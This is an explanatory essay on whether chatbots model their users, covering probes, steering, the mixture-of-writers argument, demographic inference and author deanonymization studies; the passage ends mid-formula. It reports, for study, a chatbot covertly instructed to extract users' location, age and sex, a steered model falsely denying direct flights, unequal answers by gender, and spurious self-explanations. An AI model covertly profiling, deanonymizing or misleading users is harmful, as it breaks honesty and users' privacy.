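# Whether AI systems model their users during conversation, and what collaboration without prediction would require

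## What counts as a user model and what counts as a prediction

A user model is information an AI system holds about the person it is talking to and uses to produce its replies. Older software kept this information in an explicit profile, where a programmer chose fields such as age or skill and the program filled them in. Nobody designs a profile like that for a present-day chatbot. If a chatbot does model its user, it learned to do so in training, and the information is somewhere among thousands of unlabeled numbers.

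It is unclear whether chatbots form models of their users during conversation, or whether a system could work with a person without such a model, and in particular without predicting what the person will do. People who argue about either question often misunderstand each other, because "model" and "predict" have technical meanings in machine learning and looser meanings elsewhere.

### From predicting text to answering questions

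A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the model produces a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. Almost all the probability falls on "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen words after "my favourite colour is".

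The program is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple processing units. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text, differ from one text to the next. Everyone who talks to the same chatbot normally gets the same weights, so whatever the system holds about one person must be in the text it receives (the conversation, plus any notes saved from earlier ones) and in the activations it computes from that text.

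Developers train a chat assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, code, news and web forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If it is given a transcript that alternates between a person's messages (user turns) and a helper's messages (assistant turns), and that stops where the helper would speak, it can continue the dialogue. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate assistant turns more likely and harmful ones less likely.

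Post-training changes what a language model's probabilities are for. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) separates distribution estimation, where the aim is to match how text really continues, from response prediction, where the aim is a correct answer. A forum post asking about recursion might continue with a joke, or with someone telling the poster to search before asking. A base model should give those continuations realistic probabilities, whereas an assistant should explain recursion. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports experiments in which models trained on human feedback excelled at carrying out tasks but got worse at predicting arbitrary text. Marks and colleagues still regard the post-trained model as a predictor, but of what a particular character, the Assistant, would write. In both accounts, the model predicts the assistant's side of the conversation.

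### Probes and steering

Researchers often look for a user model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a translation network. Researchers collect the network's activations for many sentences, label each sentence English or French, and adjust the probe until it can predict the label from the activations alone. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, so that p = σ(θ · x), where x is the list of activations and θ the list of weights.

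Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen vector v to its activations, so that x becomes x + Nv, where N sets the strength, and observing how the output changes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used both probes and steering on an open chat model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. Their probes read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Before steering, the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

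### Four things that "the AI models you" can mean

Suppose a person types, "My exam is Thursday, can you explain recursion?" (Recursion is a programming technique in which a function calls itself.) The claim that the AI "models" this person could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that an AI system models its user could mean only that its activations carry information about the person. For example, a probe might tell from them that the writer is a student. The usual measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about X, say whether the writer is a student, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows Y, the activations. Any value above zero counts, so the word "exam" in a message is enough by itself, and a successful probe may be detecting little more than the message's wording. Yetman compares this to a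 street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though a driver navigating by the map doesn't use that information.

An inference about the user is a conclusion about what the person is, knows, wants or feels now, which they have not stated. In the message, the user mentions an exam, a day and a topic, but not that they are a beginner or worried. If some of the activations come to stand for "worried beginner", and the reply is gentler and shorter because of them, the system has drawn an inference and used it, so it has a user model in the full sense. Showing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations that stand for "beginner" and check whether the explanation changes to match. The Hawaii result comes from a test of this kind. Yetman notes that a failed intervention is harder to interpret, because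 the behaviour may have several sufficient causes inside the network and persist when any one of them is removed.

A prediction about the user is a claim about what they will say or do next, such as asking for a practice problem, writing "I still don't get it", or closing the window. Some systems make these predictions explicitly. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that keeps an estimate s of the user's unstated condition. It learns how that condition changes from one turn to the next after the system's action a, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), and what a person in that condition would write, p(o_t | s_t). *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains a language model to write the user's turns, given a broad intent and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the person would leave. The use of a separate model suggests that predicting what a user will say or do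 is a different task from replying to them.

Inferences and forecasts can also occur separately in an ordinary chatbot. A system may treat the writer as a beginner without predicting the next message. Another may predict a follow-up question because most people who ask about recursion have one, without inferring anything about this writer.

Choice by forecast means selecting a reply because of the reaction the system expects it to produce. Let c be the conversation so far, r a possible reply and u the person's next message. A system that chooses purely by forecast picks the r that maximizes Σ_u p(u | c, r) · V(u), where V(u) scores how desirable each reaction would be. Good human tutors do something like this when they explain the stopping condition early because they know students struggle with it. The formula describes a careful tutor if V gives high scores to signs of understanding, but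 a system that holds on to people's attention if V gives high scores to more typing. Choice by forecast is therefore not sinister in itself, and much depends on V.

A system can also hold a forecast that has no effect on its choices. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asks for separate evidence that a model contains information about possible futures, that it computes them, and that they have a causal effect on what it chooses. Sion's experiment, which concerned paths through small rule-based worlds and involved no users, shows that even the first kind of evidence is hard to get. A probe of a model's activations, meant to recover the paths the model had not taken, scored 0.020, while a baseline that saw only the text and the chosen action scored 0.195. Sion does not conclude that the model held no such paths, since the result shows only that this probe failed on those cases.

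### Why "it is a predictor" does not settle the matter

Writing out what a chatbot computes when it answers makes the gap plain. For a reply r made of tokens t1, t2, t3 and so on,

p(r | c) = p(t1 | c) × p(t2 | c, t1) × p(t3 | c, t1, t2) × …

This product does not include the person's next message, u. The model predicts each token of its own reply and stops, and then the person writes u.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 models answer questions and then write the next user turn. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8 percent of a set of school maths problems. But when the Qwen3.5 models generated their most likely user turn, they almost never produced a plausible reaction to the answer, and many simply restated the question. Sampling less likely continuations raised the rate of plausible reactions for one mid-sized model from zero to 22 percent,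 so it seems to have some ability to predict users. These results don't show what a model computes while it is still answering.

A system that works by predicting tokens may still make forecasts about its user. Marks and colleagues give a short story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. Continuing the story well requires some understanding of what both of them want and believe. An assistant's next sentence might likewise depend on a prediction of how the user will react.

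The training objective also affects how these systems behave. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. This leftover effect of predicting text concerns which words are probable. It leaves open whether anything in the network represents what the student will do after reading them.

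### A working definition of non-predictive collaboration

"Non-predictive collaboration" has no settled meaning. A working definition is joint work in which the system's contributions depend on the task and on what the person has said or done, not on forecasts about the person or guesses at their unstated traits. Such guesses are excluded because inferring a hidden trait is prediction in the statistical sense, even though the trait is a present one. The definition therefore excludes formal theories in which a machine helps by working out a person's unstated goal.

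With the exam message, the system could use the topic and the deadline. It could explain recursion, offer a study plan that ends on Wednesday, and ask which programming language the course uses, since the person would be supplying the answer. It could not infer that the writer is anxious and leave out the harder material for that reason. It would still have to choose a level for the explanation, but using the same level for everyone who asks does not involve a conclusion about this writer.

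Some cases are borderline. Anyone with an exam on Thursday is a student of some kind, so "student" hardly counts as unstated. "Undergraduate" is a guess, and "beginner" is probably a worse one.

A more serious difficulty is that the system has only the text to work from. Sion observes that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the activations that follow, so every inference about the user is itself a product of what the person wrote. If "depends only on the task and what the person has said" is a claim about inputs and outputs, it would be true of nearly every chatbot. The definition is informative only if it is about how the system gets from message to reply, and whether an intermediate state that stands for an unstated trait or a future reaction helps determine the answer.

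### Describing a process and running it

This requires the philosopher W. V. Quine's distinction between rules that fit behavior and rules that guide it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English using different systems of grammar, both of which allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides the speech of only half. For Quine, fitting is a matter of true description and guiding is a matter of cause and effect, so the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone's motion but does not guide it.

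Suppose two tutoring programs both put the stopping condition at the top of every explanation of recursion. One does so because it computes that this student will probably ask about it, while the other follows a fixed template. An observer could describe both as anticipating the student's question, and the description would fit their output equally well, but only the first program makes a prediction. Ku and colleagues make a related point about probabilistic reasoning: a model of ideal inference can be useful for understanding a system that only roughly approximates it. The usefulness of a description is therefore weak evidence about how the system works.

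Developers may have chosen the template, or post-training may have reinforced it, because earlier students reacted well. In that case, expectations about people shaped the program before the conversation began, and it need not compute any during it. Sion notes the same possibility for choices in general, since a system can act on stored values without simulating anything when it decides. The template still counts as non-predictive under the working definition, because it involves no expectation about this person. A critic could fairly reply that a prediction was still made, only earlier and about a larger group of people.

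Behaviour alone will seldom tell us which of the two programs a system is running. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at every corner, and we can't tell which from her arrival. Quine's own test for guidance was that the person knows the rule and can state it. That test works for schoolboys but poorly for chatbots, because Chen and colleagues warn that language models give convincing but spurious accounts of how they reached an answer. A chatbot's statement that it did or did not anticipate the student's question is therefore weak evidence. Yetman instead requires the internal state to play a causal role. It must carry the information, the system must be able to use it, and that use must contribute to what the system reliably does. This is easier to test in a neural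 network than in a person, because researchers can run the same message twice, alter one internal state the second time, and see whether the reply changes.

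## How learning to predict text teaches a model about the writer

Pre-training documents rarely describe their authors. But different people continue the same sentence in different ways, so a model will predict better if it uses clues in the text about the writer. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a chatbot to hold information about its user.

### Why an ideal predictor infers the writer

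Let w stand for a writer, or for a type of writer. As long as the types cover everybody and do not overlap, the rules of probability give

p(next | text) = Σ_w p(w | text) × p(next | w, text)

The probability of the next word is an average of its probabilities under each type of writer, weighted by p(w | text), the probability that a writer of type w produced the text so far. By Bayes' rule, p(w | text) is proportional to p(w) × p(text | w), so a type of writer gets more weight the more common it is and the more likely it is to produce that text.

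Suppose that 10 percent of writers are British. Wherever the word comes up, British writers spell it "colour" with probability 0.95, and everyone else does so with probability 0.02. After "colour" appears, an ideal predictor puts the probability that the writer is British at

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84

A few sentences later, the writer has to name a large goods vehicle. British writers choose "lorry" with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.01. The earlier spelling raises the predictor's probability for "lorry" from 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09 to 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.01 ≈ 0.67. The spelling is related to the word for the vehicle only through the writer, so the whole increase comes from an inference about the writer.

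Training rewards the inference because it penalizes a model by −log p for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. On passages containing "colour", a predictor that keeps the probability of "lorry" at 0.09 incurs an average penalty of about 2.4 bits at that point (counting every other word as a single alternative), while one that uses the spelling incurs about 0.9 bits. The word that appears there is further evidence about the writer. If it is "truck", the probability that the writer is British falls from 0.84 to about 0.52, and if it is "lorry", the probability rises above 0.99.

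Inferring anything about a writer that affects their choice of words helps a model predict the text, and nationality is only one example. Marks and colleagues argue that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama, and that continuing a forum thread means simulating the participants' goals, styles and personalities. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a study from a research training programme called MATS, makes the same point about pre-training and on that basis measures how well a model understands a user by how well it predicts the user's words. This measure needs no list of traits, but it would give a model a high score for understanding someone who only ever types "thanks", because that is easy to predict.

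### Why the formula does not prove that the network stores a writer

The two sides of the formula are equal, but training checks only the left-hand side. A network could learn the rule "after 'colour', give 'lorry' 0.67" and make the same predictions without representing a British person. In the terms Quine used for the Danish schoolboys, the mixture fits the network's output but may or may not guide its computation.

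A model that learns to predict text probably forms an internal summary of the writer to some extent, because this takes fewer associations than linking words directly to each other. Suppose British writers favour a hundred particular words. Linking each word directly to all the others takes 9,900 associations. Linking them through one internal summary of whether the writer is British takes about 200, a hundred going in and a hundred coming out. The summary would also help with combinations of words that never occurred together in training. But a large network has room for a great many direct associations and may well use some of both.

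Even if there is a summary, we cannot tell from the formula what it summarizes, because the equation holds whether we divide writers by nationality, by age or by the newspaper they work for. When a London editor changes an American freelancer's "color" to "colour", the result is a British document by an American writer. Predicting text does not require distinguishing a British document from a British writer, but a chatbot answering the freelancer has some need to do so if the answer depends on where the freelancer lives.

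Marks and colleagues describe the view that a pre-trained model "implicitly" maintains a distribution over hypotheses about the context of a text, including what sort of author wrote it. Here "implicitly" means only that the model's predictions behave as if they came from such a distribution.

### What later training changes

Post-training can be seen as the same kind of inference, applied to the assistant. On one view that Marks and colleagues discuss, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and the model shifts weight towards the characters who would. This accounts for some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The bird names were evidence about the date, just as "colour" was evidence about the vehicle. Similarly, a model trained to write insecure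 code unprompted expressed a wish to harm people, but the broader change did not appear when the user's message in training had asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, on which post-training does nothing else, is probably too strong.

The loss also covers less of the text. In pre-training it sums over every token in a document. When developers train on dialogues, they usually sum only over the assistant's tokens:

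loss = −Σ_{i in assistant turns} log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

The user's messages still appear in the condition, to the right of the bar, so the model has to read them, but it gets no penalty for failing to predict them. It no longer learns which words go together from a user who writes "colour" and then "lorry". Training still corrects the model when misreading a message spoils the reply. It therefore still rewards inferring from the user's spelling that they are British, if that helps the model quote a price in pounds, but it doesn't reward an inference that would help only to guess the user's next sentence.

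Training on human ratings weakens the connection further. Typically, people compare two replies to the same prompt, developers train a second model to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot's weights are then adjusted to favor replies with higher predicted scores. The mixture formula shows that knowing the writer helps a model predict text, but not that it helps a model earn higher ratings. A rater who considers whether an explanation would suit the beginner who seems to have written the prompt rewards the model for noticing beginners. Other raters may prefer long, polished answers whoever is asking, which rewards the model for ignoring the writer's level of knowledge. Training on users' own reactions raises other problems, discussed later.

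### How far the user and the assistant remain two characters in one script

A base model continues the user's lines in a chat the same way it continues the assistant's, so it needs to model both speakers. Post-training concentrates on the assistant. How well the model can still write the user's lines afterward matters here, because that ability gives it some means of predicting what a user would say.

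Some chat models keep quite a lot of the base model's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. It continued the text as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, can continue a user's message in the same broken English in which it began. When the older Qwen 2.5 14B has to fill an empty user turn, it writes a request for a Python program that generates passwords. That gives some idea of which writers the model treats as likely before it has any text from the user, which is p(w) in the formula.

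Other results show the assistant's character affecting the text a model predicts for the user. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would solve a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, the assistant would write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped at "it came up", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The user was reporting a chance event, so the assistant's preferences should have made no difference. Over 50 variants of the test, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model stayed near 50 percent.

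Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, often fails to write the user's part. When it had to continue a user's message that began "I have a problem. I", it repeated the word "own" indefinitely or answered as the assistant and offered to help. The Qwen3.5 models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested had similar trouble with the user's turn. Anthropic researchers also report that while a post-trained model was processing a user's account of a dangerous painkiller overdose, before any request, its activations already pointed to words like "unsafe", unlike those of its base model.

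After post-training, the model seems to treat the user less as a character it might have to voice and more as a source of information about what the assistant should say. *Language Models Model Us* anticipated something similar. It distinguished "text authors", who write any kind of text, from "users", who write one side of a chat. It expected that post-training would give the current user a special role, and that large models would make different assumptions about users than about people in general. Most experiments on what models infer from writing study text authors, so their results may not carry over to users.

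### Inferring traits from text

The early experiments showed a model some writing and asked about its author. *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, essays of about 300 words that people had written for their profiles on the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The model chose a label, such as male or female, and the researchers compared its answers with what the profile owners had entered about themselves. It was right about gender 86 percent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 50.4 percent of the time. It was right about education 79 percent of the time, against 55.6 for the most common answer, and about ethnicity 82 percent of the time, against 60.2. Excluding essays that contained explicitly gendered words lowered accuracy on gender by only about two points.

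GPT-3.5 guessed sexual orientation with 67 percent accuracy, far below the 93 percent it would have scored by answering "straight" every time. The model could score this low and still have picked up something from the text, because a guess about a person combines the evidence in the text with a starting assumption about how common each group is, and the model's starting assumption was badly off for this site. Rescaling its probabilities to match the data cut its Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts, from 0.42 to 0.18, compared with 0.29 for a baseline that reported the proportions of each group. Accuracy rose only to 70 percent.

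*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider set of traits and a larger model. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours labelling the users' age, sex, location, income and four other attributes by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4 then guessed these attributes from the comments. Its first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2 percent of the time. In one example, GPT-4 read a comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn" and inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to about 55 percent, so the remaining wording still revealed a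 good deal about where people lived.

These figures are high partly because of how Staab and colleagues chose the material. They restricted the comments to 381 Reddit forums likely to contain personal details. They also scored the models only on labels that a human reader had felt at least "quite certain" about, which excluded cases where the text revealed nothing. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how closely GPT-4 matched a careful human reader on text in which a human could find clues.

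In one experiment, a copy of GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. Another copy played the user, following an invented profile and instructions not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time. That is impressive against a reluctant user, but a similar model may find it easier to recognize GPT-4's imitation of a 30-year-old from a certain city than to recognize a real person of that age and place.

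### Recognizing individual authors

The w in the formula can also be a single person. In 2024, a story was circulating that the base version of GPT-4 had named the blogger Gwern, with 92 percent confidence, from a 300-word comment. Two years later, anyone could try this. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column, from which it named her as the writer. It also named her from a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. For a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words.

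Others got similar results. Stevens (2026), in *claude knows who you are*, found that Opus 4.7 could identify him, a much less prominent blogger, from the standing instructions he writes for his chatbot, even after he had removed his location and some telling preferences. It also recognized another writer from a long extract of a blog post, but not from much shorter extracts. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers reproduced Piper's result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is a weaker test because the book may have been in the training data.

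Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran a much larger test on writing that no model could have memorized. One of them had helped run ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. The researchers gave each model one review at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model at the time, got 55.4 percent right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 37.7 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the test, got 5.4 percent.

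Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen before. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. For people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year the figure was 69 percent, and for people with none it was 2 percent. Desai and colleagues also asked the model to rate how well it knew each ICML reviewer from the name alone. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. This is expected from the mixture formula, because a model can consider a particular person as the writer only if it has some idea of how that person writes. It can at most place anyone else in a group. When Piper tried the test on friends who publish little under their own names, Claude could not name them, but it sometimes named other people from the same circle.

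Recognizing style is only part of how a model identifies a writer. For 34 recent research papers, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked which researchers work on that problem. The model named one of the real authors 12 percent of the time from the keywords and 53 percent of the time from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, the figure was 76 percent. Much of the success therefore comes from subject matter, and some comes from the text itself. Rewriting peer reviews contributed by Desai's co-authors and two students in a less recognizable style lowered accuracy from about 41 percent to about 15 percent, but rewriting short stories made little difference.

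In each experiment, someone asked the model to name an author. A model that can do this on request may never work out who the same person is when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, so the experiments don't establish Piper's conclusion that Claude knows exactly who it is talking to within a few exchanges of any substance. The model's explanations don't settle how it identifies authors either, since Piper found that the reasons it gave for naming her were often nonsense.

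### Ordinary conversations

Chat messages are usually shorter and less revealing than dating profiles, and most users have no body of published work. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested inference on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 English conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants reported their own age, gender, education and other characteristics. In about 60 percent of the conversations, they were told to discuss either their values or something controversial. In the rest, they could discuss whatever they liked.

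The researchers showed each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a strong open model from Moonshot, and asked it to pick a group for the user on each of seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the others. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which is the percentage of correct answers when every user gets one label.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the largest group | Choosing at random |
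|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi beat the largest-group rule only on English proficiency and gender. It tended to label people as male, native speakers, and aged 18 to 34. Probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on the activations of two smaller models did slightly better than both baselines in some layers.

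The largest-group rule is a demanding standard because it uses the make-up of the sample, which Kimi did not have. GPT-3.5 had the same difficulty with sexual orientation. Kimi beat random choice on every attribute except education, but this is weak evidence that it inferred anything from the conversations, because a model that favours common groups will beat random choice without reading them. The safest interpretation is that Kimi could infer something about a user's gender and English from a single ordinary conversation, but little that anyone could detect about the other attributes.

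The gap between this and the earlier results probably has several causes, and the most important is the kind of text. People write dating profiles to describe themselves, and Staab and colleagues looked for forums where people give personal details, whereas someone asking a chatbot why racism persists in the workplace may say nothing about their marriage. In a small test of this in *Language Models Model Us*, accuracy on gender fell from 90 to 80 percent when the text changed from dating profiles to student essays on set topics. The labels differ too. Those in PRISM come from the participants, so they include many facts that no reader could have recovered from the conversation. The human labelling of the Reddit data had filtered such facts out. Neplenbroek and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the synthetic conversations that Chen and colleagues used, in which a language model played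 users with assigned traits.

The choice of model may matter as well. Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off Kimi's extended reasoning to save computing costs, and they did not test any of the closed models that did best at naming authors. Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped most with people a model knew only slightly, and that Fable 5.2 did far better than their one open model. A stronger model might infer more from the PRISM conversations, but it would still be limited by how much the users revealed in them, which nobody knows.

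### When the topic does the work

Neplenbroek and colleagues set out to explain why chatbots sometimes give different advice to different groups. They added a question to the end of each real conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for in a given job, and recorded the answers of three open models. Some differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where the recommended salary differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Salary recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

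The topics a person had discussed predicted the models' answers much better than the person's demographic group did. On a second collection of conversations, one statistical model explained 78 percent of the variation in the salaries recommended by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the topics were its strongest predictors. Recommended salaries tended to be higher after talk of luxury travel and lower after talk of budgets or job hunting. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, gave two users who had discussed the same topic recommendations that differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they did not. When the users had discussed different topics, the average differences were $1,677 and $1,681, respectively.

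Topics are not spread evenly over the population, however. Younger participants in PRISM were more likely to talk about looking for work, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why younger users got slightly lower ones. The chatbot could be guessing people's ages and adjusting its advice, but this could equally be the "colour" and "lorry" shortcut on a larger scale, with "job search" lowering the salary directly and nothing in the network standing for age. Including topic in the statistical models reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15 percent. The researchers also told the language models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user. That worked for political questions but made little difference elsewhere, as one would expect if most of the effect didn't depend on the models inferring those characteristics,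 although models can also simply fail to follow such an instruction.

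## Reading user attributes with probes, and what the wording already gives away

Researchers have to examine a chatbot's activations to learn whether it forms a picture of its user without being asked, and much of this work builds on the 2024 dashboard study by Chen and colleagues. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces that study to a 2023 conversation in which the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in that language what she should wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. Portuguese grammar revealed the guess, but in English the same guess could have shaped the advice without showing in the wording. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot might be assuming.

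### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

A probe needs labelled examples, and few collections of real chats record who the users were. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model write conversations in which the user had an assigned attribute, which served as the label. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes. Age had four groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), gender had two, and education and socioeconomic status had three each. The researchers initially included a non-binary category but dropped it after finding that the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

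They trained two sets of probes on activations from LLaMa2Chat-13B. For the reading probes, they added the beginning of an answer, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at the point where the model was about to supply the missing word. For the control probes, they added nothing and took the activations at the end of the user's message. The reading probes picked the right group 94 to 98 percent of the time, and the control probes 91 to 96 percent. Always choosing the most common group would have scored 25 percent on age and 50 percent on gender.

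The reading probes scored higher, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation. To complete that sentence, the model has to come up with an age, which it may never do while explaining recursion. A control probe reads the state from which the model would begin its reply, so it comes closer to measuring a user model in the full sense.

### Steering the replies

Chen and colleagues used the probes' own weights as the steering vector. If a probe computes σ(θ · x), replacing x with x + Nθ changes the number inside the brackets to

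θ · x + N|θ|²

so a positive N always makes the probe more confident that the user is, say, upper class. That much is arithmetic, and a change in the probe's reading after steering is therefore no evidence about the model. The evidence has to come from the replies.

The project's page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, describes how LLaMa2Chat recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers raised the steering strength N for "upper class", although the chat history stayed the same. The probes that read attributes most accurately did not steer best, so the researchers steered with the control probes, which had found different directions in the same activations.

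In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several open chat models. They steered the models' replies to 120 requests and compared them with replies to prompts that stated the user's attribute. They report that steering and stating the attribute had the same effects on the output, and that the price of suggested items again rose step by step with the strength of steering.

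### The dashboard and what its users said

The 2024 study also showed users what the probes inferred about them. Its prototype, TalkTuner, has a panel beside the chat window that displays the probes' confidence in each attribute after every turn. Users can press a button to increase an attribute and have the chatbot answer again. With "male" switched on, for example, it suggested more masculine clothes.

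Nineteen people, whom Weaver describes as students, tried it. After six turns of conversation, the probes averaged 78 percent accuracy on the participants' age, gender and education. The test used real users but was easy, since "adult" and "college" would probably have been right for most of a group of students before they typed anything.

Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed and was so accurate. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future. Participants' trust in the chatbot depended on how accurate its picture of them seemed. Some found through the dashboard that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men, and discoveries like this often lowered their trust. One was uncomfortable with an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". Another reasoned that if the user model was always there, it was better to be able to see and adjust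 it. A third said that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low".

All of this assumes that the panel shows what the chatbot has inferred about the user. It might show only what anyone could infer from the wording of the conversation, in which case the participants were judging a text classifier.

### What a word counter can read

That possibility is easy to test, because counting words requires no language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, split the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released into single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. Garg weighted the counts of these pieces with TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives more weight to pieces found in few conversations. Garg then trained simple classifiers to predict the user's attribute from the weighted counts and tested them on a held-out fifth of the conversations.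 A linear classifier, the same kind of tool as a linear probe, did best on every attribute.

| Attribute | Most common group | Word counter (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U for the reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
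| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scored within the word counter's margin of error. Every control probe scored below the word counter, by more than that margin on age and education. A panel driven by word counts would have shown almost the same readings on these conversations, but word counts could not have been used to control the model.

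The counter did equally well when given only the user's turns (0.91 to 0.98), so it was relying on what the role-players wrote rather than on how the chatbot responded to them. This is unsurprising, since a language model playing a child, for example, will probably mention homework.

Garg also trained the counter on the GPT-3.5 conversations alone and tested it on the Llama ones. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, and Garg concludes that part of what it had learned was how GPT-3.5 writes such characters. This explanation fits the age and status results, since a counter trained on Llama's own conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. It fits the gender result less well, since the Llama-trained counter scored only 0.77. The men and women Llama wrote seem to have been harder to tell apart by their words, whichever conversations the counter was trained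 on.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns this comparison into a general scale for probe scores. Let T be the thing a probe tries to read, here the user's attribute. Let I be all the information the model received, here the conversation, and O some restricted description of it, here the word counts. The floor is the share of the variation in T that anyone could predict from O alone:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

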